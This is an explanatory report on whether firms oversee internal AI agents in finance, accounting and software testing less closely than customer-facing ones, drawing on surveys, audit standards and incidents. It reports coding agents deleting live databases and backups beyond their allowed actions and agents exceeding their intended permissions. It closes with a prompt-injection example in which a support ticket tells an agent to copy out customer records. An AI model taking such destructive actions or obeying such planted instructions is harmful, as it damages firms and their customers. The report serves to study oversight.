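# Oversight of Internal AI Agents in Finance, Accounting and Software Testing

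## What are internal AI agents, and what are internal controls?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions through other software. Companies now give agents office work such as matching the ledger against the bank statement, preparing payments to suppliers and testing software before release. These are internal agents because their work goes to the firm's own staff and systems, whereas customer-facing agents deal directly with customers or the public. People often claim that firms guard their customer-facing AI closely and leave internal agents with little oversight. Surveys of oversight can partly test this claim, but judging it requires some terms from both AI engineering and accounting.

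### What an agent does that older software does not

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, with a language model deciding along the way which actions to take, in what order and how many. The paper calls this sequence an execution path. Each result feeds the next step, so what a database search returns in step two becomes part of the model's input in step three.

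Offices already had chatbots and rule-based bots. A chatbot produces text that a person has to act on. A rule-based bot can act, but only by following a script that someone wrote in advance. This is called robotic process automation (RPA). In FM magazine's *What agentic AI will mean for finance*, Andrew Kenney writes that RPA tends to struggle when circumstances change. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) compares a conventional workflow to a recipe and an agent to a chef who improvises.

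Reconciliation, the check that two records of the same money agree, shows how a bot, a chatbot and an agent differ. It takes up much of the month-end close, when a firm completes, checks and finalizes its accounts for the month. Suppose the ledger shows three unpaid invoices for one customer, of $4,000, $2,500 and $1,500, and the bank statement shows a single receipt of $7,975. A bot that matches on amount finds no match and leaves all four lines for a person. A chatbot given both lists may suggest that the customer paid all three invoices at once and the bank kept a $25 fee, but a person still has to confirm this and post the entry. An agent can find the customer's payment notice in the mailbox, check the sum, match the lines, draft an entry for the fee and move on to the next item.

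Preparing a supplier payment is similar. A bot can copy the amount from an invoice if it has a template for the layout. An agent can read an unfamiliar invoice, find the matching purchase order, find that the warehouse received 90 units but the supplier billed for 100, write to the supplier about the difference and queue a corrected payment. Letting the agent release the money is a separate decision. Sarah Ghosh, a finance leader in the UK civil service, told FM magazine that preparing accounts seemed a good and fairly safe place to start, with human review, while tasks that pay money out were riskier.

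The older tool in software testing is a script that repeats the same steps on every run, such as putting two items in the basket, applying a discount code and checking that the total is right. A testing agent can read a programmer's latest change, write a new test for it, run the test, look at any failure, and then edit the test or the program until the test passes.

### Where "internal" stops

The airline agent that Bulycheva and Schmedders describe is clearly customer-facing because it rebooks delayed passengers and processes refunds within a tight set of rules. An agent that reconciles the same airline's bank accounts is internal. The distinction depends on who receives the work directly, but an internal agent's errors can still affect people outside the company. Bulycheva and Schmedders repeat an example from the consulting firm McKinsey in which an agent that processes credit data mistakes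 short-term debt for income. No customer deals with that agent, but its error affects a credit score and then a loan decision. Similarly, a wrong journal entry can reach investors through the published accounts, and a fault that a testing agent misses reaches every user of the product.

Outsiders can also interact with internal agents. The payment agent above reads invoices that suppliers wrote and sends them e-mail, but it is still internal because suppliers are not customers. "Internal" describes where an agent's work goes first and is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do.

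### Internal controls, with examples from before AI

Accountants used internal controls to catch mistakes in back-office work long before language models existed. COSO, a committee of professional bodies, publishes the standard framework for internal control and added guidance on AI in 2026. It defines internal control as a process that a firm's board, managers and staff carry out to give "reasonable assurance" that the firm will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. This definition includes controls that have little to do with the accounts, such as a factory's rule that only licensed drivers may use the forklifts. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that reasonable assurance is less than certainty, and that US securities law sets it at the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their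 own affairs. The cost of a control may count in deciding what is reasonable.

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the part of internal control that keeps material errors, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors, out of published accounts. Most US public companies must assess their ICFR every year and publish the result. In an example from the Center for Audit Quality, someone matches a vendor's invoice to the delivery receipt before anyone authorizes payment. This control is preventive because it stops an error from happening, while a bank reconciliation is detective because it finds an error that has already happened. A firm that gives reconciliation to an agent is therefore automating one of its controls as well as a routine task.

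Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may both carry out and approve the same transaction. More broadly, it means splitting conflicting parts of a job between people. In the Center for Audit Quality's example, one employee has access to the supply room and another keeps the inventory records, so a thief would need an accomplice to hide the theft. The guide gives two reasons: two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, and two people are less likely to make the same mistake. Both reasons assume the two are independent, and two agents running on the same language model may not be.

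IT general controls apply to the software that other controls depend on. They cover access to that software, changes to it and its operation. A payroll department in the 1990s, for example, might have let only two programmers change the program that calculated wages, and required a third person to test each change before it went live. When a program feeds the ledger, testing that program helps make the ledger trustworthy.

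An audit trail is a record that lets a later reviewer reconstruct who or what did each step, and on what authority. In a paper office, it was a folder containing the purchase order, the signed delivery note, the invoice with a manager's initials and the check stub. US rules set a standard for such records, since the official definition of ICFR includes keeping records that reflect a company's transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail".

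The most serious type of control failure is a material weakness. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for audits of ICFR, defines this as a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be caught in time. A material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has occurred. For example, if a retailer lets one storekeeper count the year-end stock, value it and enter the total, and nobody checks the work, the weakness exists even if the total is correct. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its ICFR effective. Auditors also may not conclude that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts.

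### Limits on what a model says and controls on what an agent does

A guardrail is a technical limit on what an AI system may say or do. Many familiar guardrails limit what it says, such as filters that block abusive language or personal data, and instructions to avoid certain subjects. These suit a customer-service chatbot, which usually does harm through its words. They are much less useful for an agent that prepares payments. The message "Payment of $48,000 to Acme Ltd. is ready for approval" would pass these filters because it contains no abusive language or personal data. Controls on this agent need to check whether Acme delivered anything, whether the bank account is really Acme's, and whether the same agent changed the account number an hour earlier.

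Kaptein and colleagues sort the available mechanisms by what each can stop. Instructions in a prompt make a forbidden action less likely but don't block it. Checks inside the agent's own code can also fail, since an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. A content filter inspects one message at a time. Access control does block actions, so an agent without permission to send e-mail cannot send any. But permissions usually don't depend on what the agent has already done. An agent that may read a confidential database and may also send e-mail can leak the database, and neither step looks wrong by itself. They therefore want a separate system, outside the agent, that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far.

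Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not show how well such a system would work. The underlying idea is more familiar to accountants than to software engineers. Segregation of duties is already a rule about sequences of actions, since it bars whoever entered an invoice from approving it. Accounting software can enforce that rule against an agent as easily as against a clerk, provided the agent has its own system account. If the agent uses two employees' logins, the software treats it as two people and allows the payment.

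### Why varying outputs weaken older controls

Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, and auditors rely on this. The PCAOB lets them use benchmarking for fully automated controls, which means testing the control once to set a baseline. In later years, if the auditor confirms that the control has not changed and that the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work, the auditor may conclude that the control remains effective without repeating the test. The control also depends on the data it uses. For example, a program that calculates interest needs an accurate table of rates.

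An agent can stop working correctly even when nothing about it has changed. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent, given the same task, may take different paths on different runs, and that this variability is part of what makes agents useful. The agent that matched the $7,975 receipt correctly in June may, with the same model and instructions, post the $25 to the wrong account in July.

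If a rule-based bot handles a certain kind of item correctly once, it will do so every time, so one test is enough. Suppose instead that an agent gets 98% of such items right, with errors occurring at random. An auditor who examines 25 of them will find no errors about 60% of the time (0.98 to the 25th power is 0.60), even though an agent handling 10,000 items a month would make about 200 mistakes in that month.

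Firms can still control agents. People vary from day to day too, and auditors have always handled this by sampling their work and having others review it. Agents are awkward to control because they vary somewhat as people do, but work at the volume of a machine and in places where the firm's procedures may expect a machine's consistency. One remedy is to limit the agent's role. Bulycheva and Schmedders advise firms to fix the steps of a process in ordinary software and call on a language model only where the material is ambiguous, with a defined fallback when the model is uncertain. Firms can then test the fixed steps as they did before and need new tests only for the model's part.

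### How widely companies use agents in these functions

Estimates for 2026 range from 5% to 88%, mostly because the surveys measure different things. The broadest survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people in May and June and counted as agents only systems capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". At companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% of respondents said their organization was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The shares for single functions are far lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists McKinsey's figures as 12% for IT, 10% for software engineering and 5% for strategy and corporate finance. "Scaling" excludes pilots and experiments, and McKinsey doesn't report accounting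 or testing separately.

Vendors report much more use in finance. In a survey for Maximor, which sells finance software, 88% of chief financial officers said they already used at least one agentic tool in accounting and finance, according to CFO Dive. The Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work, but can CFOs trust it* reports that the survey covered 100 CFOs at companies with revenue of $50 million to $500 million. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* reports that about half of them put the agents' share of accounting and finance tasks at between a quarter and a half, and another 27% put it between a half and three-quarters. Those shares are hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 5%, even though the questions differed, and some of the CFOs may well be counting ordinary automation as agents. Medius' *AI and Trust*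 (2026), also from a vendor, found a figure in between, with 38% of finance professionals having agentic AI running in some finance processes.

*Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. This is the nearest figure for AI agents in supplier payments, but it covers AI of every kind, and it is not known how many of those systems are agents.

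Most software testing teams use AI, but few let it work fully autonomously. In a survey of just over 250 testing leaders by BrowserStack, which sells a testing platform, 94% of teams used AI in testing and 12% had reached full autonomy, according to The Tribune's *New BrowserStack report finds 94% of teams use AI in testing*. Writing test cases and test data was among the most common uses, according to TechIntelPro's *BrowserStack releases State of AI in Software Testing 2026 report* (2026). Agents are also spreading fast among the programmers whose work these teams check. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 40% of developers reported using agents at work every day in April 2026. Among all respondents, daily use rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37%, but the 2026 figure comes from a separate pulse survey, so some of the rise may reflect who answered.

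## Are internal agents really supervised less than customer-facing ones?

People who say internal agents are supervised less usually present this as an observation from experience. *Internal AI Tools vs. External AI Products* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, opens by stating that most teams assume internal AI tools need less safety work than customer-facing products, and argues that internal tools often need more.

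Statements like this claim both that internal agents get little oversight and that they get less than customer-facing agents in the same firm. Either can be true without the other, since a firm could neglect both kinds equally, or watch its internal agents closely and its customer-facing agents even more closely. The surveys published in 2026 give a fair amount of evidence that oversight of agents in general is patchy, but they contain almost nothing that compares the two kinds.

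### What the main surveys measured

The main figures come from four surveys. The consulting firm Deloitte published one in its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, and the audit and advisory firm Grant Thornton published another in its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). The Harris Poll ran the third, which WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) is based on. The fourth, Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), covers agents that communicate with customers.

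| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Consulting and audit | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their firms' AI programs | Does the firm have a mature governance model for AI agents? | 21% said yes |
| Grant Thornton | Audit and advice | 950 senior leaders in 10 industries, 313 of them in finance roles | Has the board set expectations for AI governance? | 48% said no |
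| WitnessAI | AI security software | 300 US executives (100 in the C-suite, 200 vice presidents) | Are you fully confident in your view of the AI tools, models and agents that access company data? | 68% of the C-suite and 46% of vice presidents said yes |
| Sinch | Communications infrastructure | 2,527 decision-makers in 10 countries | Has the firm ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure? | 74% of firms with agents in production said yes |

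The results from Deloitte, Grant Thornton and WitnessAI cover all of a firm's AI or all of its agents together, and Sinch's cover only customer-facing agents. An overall figure can't show a difference between the groups it combines. Suppose a survey found that firms continuously monitor 50% of their agents, and that half of all agents are internal. Firms could be monitoring 50% of each kind, or 80% of customer-facing agents and 20% of internal ones, or the reverse.

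The overall figures are some evidence about internal agents, because so much business AI is internal. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that four of the five most common uses of AI among financial firms were back-office ones, led by process automation at 79%. The exception was customer support, at 74%. If governance is weak across a firm's AI, a good part of that weakness is probably in the back office. This supports the claim that internal agents get little oversight, but it doesn't show whether they get less than customer-facing ones.

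Grant Thornton also found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, while 46% had not made AI risk part of their ongoing oversight. Only 11% of respondents had a board that met all three of its tests for strong oversight: attending briefings on AI, setting expectations for AI governance and including AI in regular board or committee work. One in five firms had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure. But these figures are a weak guide to how closely a firm supervises any particular agent, because a firm whose board has never discussed agents may still have a finance department that checks every payment.

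### How the questions and the sponsors shape the numbers

Many of these questions set a high standard, which makes the group that falls short look large. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of the full chain of actions. A firm with strict limits and good records but no real-time monitoring might well say it lacks mature governance. Grant Thornton reports that 78% of executives were less than strongly confident of passing an outside audit of their AI governance at 90 days' notice, which would include anyone who felt fairly confident. But Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* reported this as nearly 8 in 10 executives saying their company couldn't pass.

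*AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) is a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries by Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. In it, 34% of executives said their firm always applies the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people. Okta concluded that nearly two-thirds of firms apply weaker controls to agents, but that figure presumably includes firms that usually apply the same controls. The survey compares agents with employees, so it can't show whether internal agents have weaker controls than customer-facing ones.

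All of these sponsors sell something that a worried executive might buy. Sinch, for example, reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, its own product, was the strongest predictor of success with AI agents. Outside pollsters ran the WitnessAI and Okta surveys, and there is no reason to think anyone invented answers. A sponsor's commercial interest has more influence on which questions are included and which results lead the report. None of these companies would gain much from finding that a firm's ordinary accounting controls already cover its agents. Their interest should tend to make oversight look worse overall, but it has no obvious effect on the comparison between internal and customer-facing agents.

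Some less prominent survey results are more reassuring and show that human review is common, though far from universal. In Grant Thornton's survey, only 5% of respondents said their firms let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, and 60% said their firms limited agents to automating moderate-risk tasks. In a poll by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people step in only after an alert. Another 20% didn't know.

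Okoone's *Enterprises adopted AI agents prematurely without the necessary governance controls in place* cites a less reassuring finding from VentureBeat Research that around two-thirds of enterprises let agents change live software without human review or plan to within 12 months. The share already doing so could be much smaller, because the total includes firms that only plan to. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Grant Thornton's 5%, unless many firms don't regard a change to live software as a high-stakes decision.

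### What Sinch's rollback figure shows

Sinch's 74% stands out in the table, but it is easy to misread. *Pilot purgatory is over* (Sinch, 2026) describes its respondents as the leaders responsible for their organization's AI communications strategy, so they could report on agents that deal with customers but would not necessarily know about one that reconciles bank accounts. The 74% also applies only to firms that had put an agent into production. Sinch says 62% of firms had agents in production, so the share of all firms surveyed would be nearer 46%. The question was whether a firm had ever rolled back an agent, so a firm that withdrew one of its thirty agents counts the same as one that withdrew all of them.

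Firms with agents in production most often named leaks of personal or customer data as the cause (31%), followed by false statements or risk to the brand (21%), an inability to audit what the agent had done (17%), and other governance failures (6%). People outside the firm can see most of these failures. If an agent tells one customer another customer's address, the firm is likely to hear about it the same day.

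A rollback also requires someone inside the firm to notice the problem and have the authority to switch the agent off. The rollback rate is therefore partly a measure of oversight, which may explain why it was higher than average in the survey, at 81%, among firms that described their guardrails as fully mature. In the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, attributes the higher rate to "better monitoring and control". *Control*, a report from the document-management software company Box, makes the same argument about incident counts, which it says are lower at early-stage firms partly because those firms fail to detect some incidents.

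Better detection is a plausible explanation, but firms with mature guardrails may also run more agents and have run them for longer, giving them more chances to shut one down at least once. In financial services, Sinch found that firms with more mature guardrails were also further along in deployment. The survey can't separate the two effects.

No matching figure exists for internal agents, and one would be hard to interpret without knowing how many failures had occurred. If 20% of firms had rolled back an internal agent, this might mean that internal agents cause less trouble, or that nobody had noticed it. An agent can post bank fees to the wrong account for months without anyone complaining.

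Zapier, which sells workflow automation, provides slightly more direct evidence because it reports both internal and customer-facing effects from one group of executives. Of these, 47% said problems with AI workflows had increased manual work or operating costs, and 41% said such problems had caused errors that reached clients or customers. This suggests that internal damage is at least as common as damage that customers see. But the figures don't show which agents were responsible, since an internal agent can cause an error that a customer sees. They also measure harm that people noticed, not the controls in place.

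### How many firms know which agents they run

An agent inventory is a firm's list of the agents it runs, with the purpose, access and owner of each. Inventories matter for surveys as well as for firms, because executives who answer questions about oversight can describe only the agents they know about.

Few firms have a complete inventory of their AI agents. Seventy percent of WitnessAI's respondents were using or piloting agents, and among these only 18% said that all their agents were on a formal inventory with approval from the security team. Continuous monitoring was in place at 49%, and 12% reported minimal or no formal oversight. The 18% excludes firms with nearly complete inventories, such as one that had listed 95 of its 100 agents. A Deloitte study of banks is more informative because it measured partial coverage. It found that 72% of banks had less than half of their AI use cases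 in a central register, and that 44% monitored risk throughout the life of their agentic AI projects. These use cases include AI of every kind, so the share of agents in the registers could be higher or lower.

Senior people tend to be more confident than their staff that they can see how their organization uses AI. In WitnessAI's survey, the gap between the C-suite (68%) and vice presidents (46%) is unlikely to be due to sampling error, even though the groups had only 100 and 200 people. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* describes a similar gap in a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners, sponsored by the software company OpenText. In that survey, 65% of top executives said their organization had tools or processes to respond to certain kinds of AI misuse, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. In Okta's survey, 90% of executives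 were confident in their view of the AI tools in use, while 52% of workers admitted using AI at work without approval. An unapproved tool may be only a chatbot, so the 52% doesn't measure how common hidden agents are.

The people closest to the work probably know better than top executives what it involves, though these gaps don't prove the executives wrong, since a vice president may see a smaller part of the firm. If so, surveys that rely on top executives will understate the weaknesses, even though the sponsors have an interest in making them look large.

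Slow approval procedures can keep agents off the list. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, based on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Some of those organizations still reviewed AI projects with procedures designed for six-month IT programs. Some teams stop asking for approval when they have to wait a month for it to run a two-week experiment.

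WitnessAI also asked where ungoverned or unsanctioned AI use most commonly occurs. Respondents could choose several departments, and 47% named IT and infrastructure, ahead of sales and business development at 34% and marketing and communications at 33%. This is weak evidence that internal agents are supervised less, because a department's agents may serve either staff or customers. IT mostly serves the firm's own staff, but it may also build the customer chatbot, and a salesperson may use an agent to update an internal forecast. Finance is not among the five departments in WitnessAI's list.

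The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, reports that firms run agents in IT, security, engineering and customer-facing functions, and that these agents often exceed their intended permissions. This is worrying for both internal and customer-facing agents.

### The studies that come closest to a comparison

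No published survey seems to have measured the controls on internal and customer-facing agents in the same firms. The best substitute is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with engineers who build agents. It included 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, carried out between April and November 2025, and focused on the 86 survey responses that described agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 52% mainly served the firm's own employees and 40% served external customers.

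In the interviews, teams described tighter technical limits on external-facing agents than on internal ones. They fixed the sequence of actions, allowed access only to chosen document stores and required human approval at critical steps. The longest instructions, some over 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), also tended to be for client-facing agents that needed extensive guardrails.

Internal agents had limits too. One team's agent, which investigated software incidents and wrote reports for engineers, could read the production systems but not change them. Of all the deployed agents in the survey, 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams also said they had deployed agents internally first partly because more human oversight was available there. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that customer-facing agents face tighter technical limits,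 but it suggests that internal agents get, if anything, more human supervision.

The study by Pan and colleagues is limited evidence on whether internal agents are supervised less. The researchers recruited their first interviewees through their own professional network, and firms with embarrassing agents had little reason to take part. The researchers also did not count how many internal and external agents had each control. An expert who is available to check an agent's work may not check it.

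Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report they wrote at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. They consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Internal agents were mostly productivity tools, such as coding and research assistants. People could review their output or, if it was code, test it with a program. External agents had narrow tasks and strict guardrails, and some would refuse to answer a customer if they could find no source for the answer. The consultations were informal, and the report gives no counts.

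EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, doesn't sell AI products, and its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) collected responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal and 36% customer-facing, and most of the customer-facing ones were still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA describes insurers as starting with internal processes and "maintaining strong human oversight". According to the law firm RPC's summary, *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, insurers were reluctant to let agents act freely, particularly with customers. This again suggests that firms are more cautious with customer-facing agents, but these firms also claim to supervise their internal tools well. Insurers have a reason to sound careful when answering their supervisor, and the survey covered generative AI in general, most of which doesn't act as an agent.

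This evidence does not establish that internal agents are supervised less than customer-facing ones. It is fairly likely that firms put tighter technical limits on what customer-facing agents can say and do. Whether internal agents also get less human review is unknown, and the little evidence available suggests they may get more.

### Finance has controls that these surveys don't count

There is also a good argument that the claim is wrong for finance, which is among the most heavily controlled functions in a listed company. Suppose an agent at such a company drafts a journal entry for $300,000 of unpaid legal fees. The accounting software may hold any entry above $50,000 until the controller approves it. Someone compares legal costs with the budget at month-end, and the external auditor may later ask to see the lawyers' invoices. These checks apply whether a person or an agent drafted the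 entry. The same company's customer chatbot might have only a content filter and a manager who reads a sample of conversations each week.

This company's executives could truthfully tell WitnessAI that they have no complete agent inventory, and tell Deloitte that their agent governance is immature. The company would then count as poorly governed in both surveys, even though its accounting agent faces more independent checks than its chatbot.

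This argument holds only if the old controls still cover the agent's work. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests that firms ask whether they could reconstruct, for an auditor, the full history of a randomly chosen transaction that an agent carried out across several systems. It also asks whether they check segregation of duties along the whole chain of a transaction or only inside each system. If an agent added a supplier in the purchasing system and then approved that supplier's invoice in the accounting system, checks inside each system would find only a permitted action and miss the conflict. PwC sells help with such problems, but the questions are reasonable for any finance department.

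Regulated firms are not obviously better prepared. In Grant Thornton's survey, banks were more likely than any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. Only 50 of the 950 respondents worked in banking, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is consistent with Deloitte's finding that most banks have registered less than half of their AI use cases. Banks may also be more willing to call a control untested because they have stricter standards for testing.

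Supervision matters because some agents do high-stakes work. In a survey by Kore.ai, which sells agent software, 26% of agents approved or denied decisions and 15% handled financial transactions, according to eCommerceNews.

The argument is much weaker for software testing. Controls over program changes apply when a program feeds the ledger, as with payroll or billing. A company that tests a mobile game or an internal scheduling tool may have no outside auditor who looks at its tests. If internal agents do have less oversight, the gap is probably wider in testing than in accounting, and wider at private firms that don't have to report on their internal controls.

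### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would compare one internal agent with one customer-facing agent in each firm, so that differences between firms in industry, size or security budget could not explain a gap in supervision. Researchers would choose the firms at random instead of relying on a vendor's contacts. They would pick the agents from a list they compiled themselves, using each firm's system accounts, access logs and software bills. This would catch agents that the executives had never heard of.

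The two agents would need to be capable of similar damage. Otherwise the study might find only that firms put stronger controls on riskier agents, which is sensible. The Brazilian bank Bradesco, one of the organizations in the AWS interviews that Markovic describes, sorts its AI projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Researchers could match agents on the first two criteria and on whether the agent can change records or move money. They should not match on human involvement, because that is part of what the study would measure.

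For each agent, the researchers would use documents and logs to record whether it had its own account, which actions needed approval, what share of its work a person had reviewed in the past month, and when anyone last tested it. They would count ordinary accounting controls as well as AI-specific ones. With the firm's permission, they could also plant harmless errors and time how long the firm took to notice them. For example, they could plant a duplicate invoice in a test account for the internal agent and a wrong delivery date in a dummy customer's order for the customer-facing one.

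A sample of 300 firms would probably be enough to detect a difference. Suppose 30% of them continuously monitored only the customer-facing agent, 15% monitored only the internal one, and the rest treated both alike. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Getting access would be harder, because few firms would open their logs to outside researchers. Financial supervisors and audit regulators could ask for the logs, and they have no commercial interest in the result because they don't sell monitoring software.

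## Why would firms guard the customer-facing side first?

Practitioners offer six explanations for why firms seem to put tighter technical limits on customer-facing agents than on internal ones. Customers report errors quickly, public failures are damaging, firms trust their own staff, anyone can build an internal agent without approval, buyers think of internal agents as productivity tools, and guardrail products mostly check text. All six could be true at once, and no published study seems to have tested them against each other. Some are supported by data or documented cases, and others only by opinion.

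### How quickly errors come to light

Customers may complain about a chatbot's wrong answer within days, but a misposted bank fee can stay in the ledger until someone reviews the account. A manager who hears about chatbot errors every week and ledger errors once a year will probably spend more on checking the chatbot, even if both kinds of error are equally common.

Nobody has published data on how long agents' ledger errors last, but studies of fraud and of corrected accounts give a rough idea. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Billing schemes lasted a median of 14 months, and financial statement fraud lasted a median of 24. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and customers supplied 21% of the tips, so customers exposed only about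 9% of all cases. Honest errors may well surface sooner, because most fraudsters hide what they do.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, mostly involve honest errors. The Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) attributes only about 3% of restatements from 2013 to 2022 to fraud. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the same research, the corrected accounts covered 1.44 years on average, and 1.60 years for the most serious restatements. These figures only roughly indicate how long the errors went unnoticed, and they exclude errors that companies caught before publishing.

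Accounting errors that escape the monthly checks therefore seem to last a long time. It is less clear whether the delay in finding them leads to weaker guardrails. If it did, firms would probably closely guard the internal agents whose errors are obvious at once, such as coding agents that can break a live system. The public cases described below include coding agents with very weak limits, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

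### Lawsuits, bad press and the Air Canada case

The standard example of a costly public failure is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still got no refund.

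Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision also contains an error that is easier to miss. The two fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36, but it gives the total as C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.

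The award was trivial for an airline, but the case was widely publicized. CTV News covered it in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, and so did law firms as far away as Britain, including Pinsent Masons. In Canada, McMillan's *A Word of Caution* used the case as a warning to companies, while noting that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The case is therefore good evidence that firms answer for what automated systems tell customers, but it provides little evidence about agents that take actions.

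Bedassee (2026), in *Internal Agents*, an article for the testing company Testlio, argues that customer-facing agents get most of the attention because they are visible and anyone can take a screenshot of a bad answer. When an internal agent misposts an invoice, no one outside the firm has a screenshot of the error.

### Has an internal error produced a comparable case?

Internal agents have caused public failures, but the well-known ones come from software development. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

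The clearest case is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database and all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage that also disrupted its customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident publicly as a warning to other companies.

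A larger firm may dispute that AI was to blame. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to spread.

There seems to be no public case in which a court or regulator held a firm liable for an honest error by its accounting or payments agent. KPMG's *Trends in Material Weaknesses* (2025) studied the weaknesses that 238 public companies reported for financial years ending by June 2025. It describes problems such as short staffing, poorly managed user access and weak reviews, and does not mention errors by AI agents. But many finance agents are newer than the period studied, and a company might well report an agent's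 error as a failure of review or access without mentioning the agent.

This lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that finance agents are safe, because few firms report their own AI failures. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily.

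Databases based on news stories also over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). A year of misposted bank fees would be unlikely to make the news. Some errors do leave the back office, though. In a survey covered by *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), more than a quarter of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or outsiders.

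If fear of liability drives oversight, firms should also guard internal work that carries legal risk. That prediction fits the contrast between finance at listed companies and software testing fairly well. Liability is probably the best supported of the six explanations, although there is no evidence that firms tightened controls on their chatbots because of Moffatt's case.

### Trust in staff

The engineering blog tianpan.co argues that teams treat everything a customer types as potentially hostile, but don't consider how someone might misuse an internal tool, because its users are colleagues. The tool gets whatever access the employee or the engineer who installed it already had. In the blog's example, an engineer is allowed to read customer records to fix faults, so an agent working for that engineer can read them too. An attacker could then hide instructions in a customer support ticket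 telling the agent to copy the records out.

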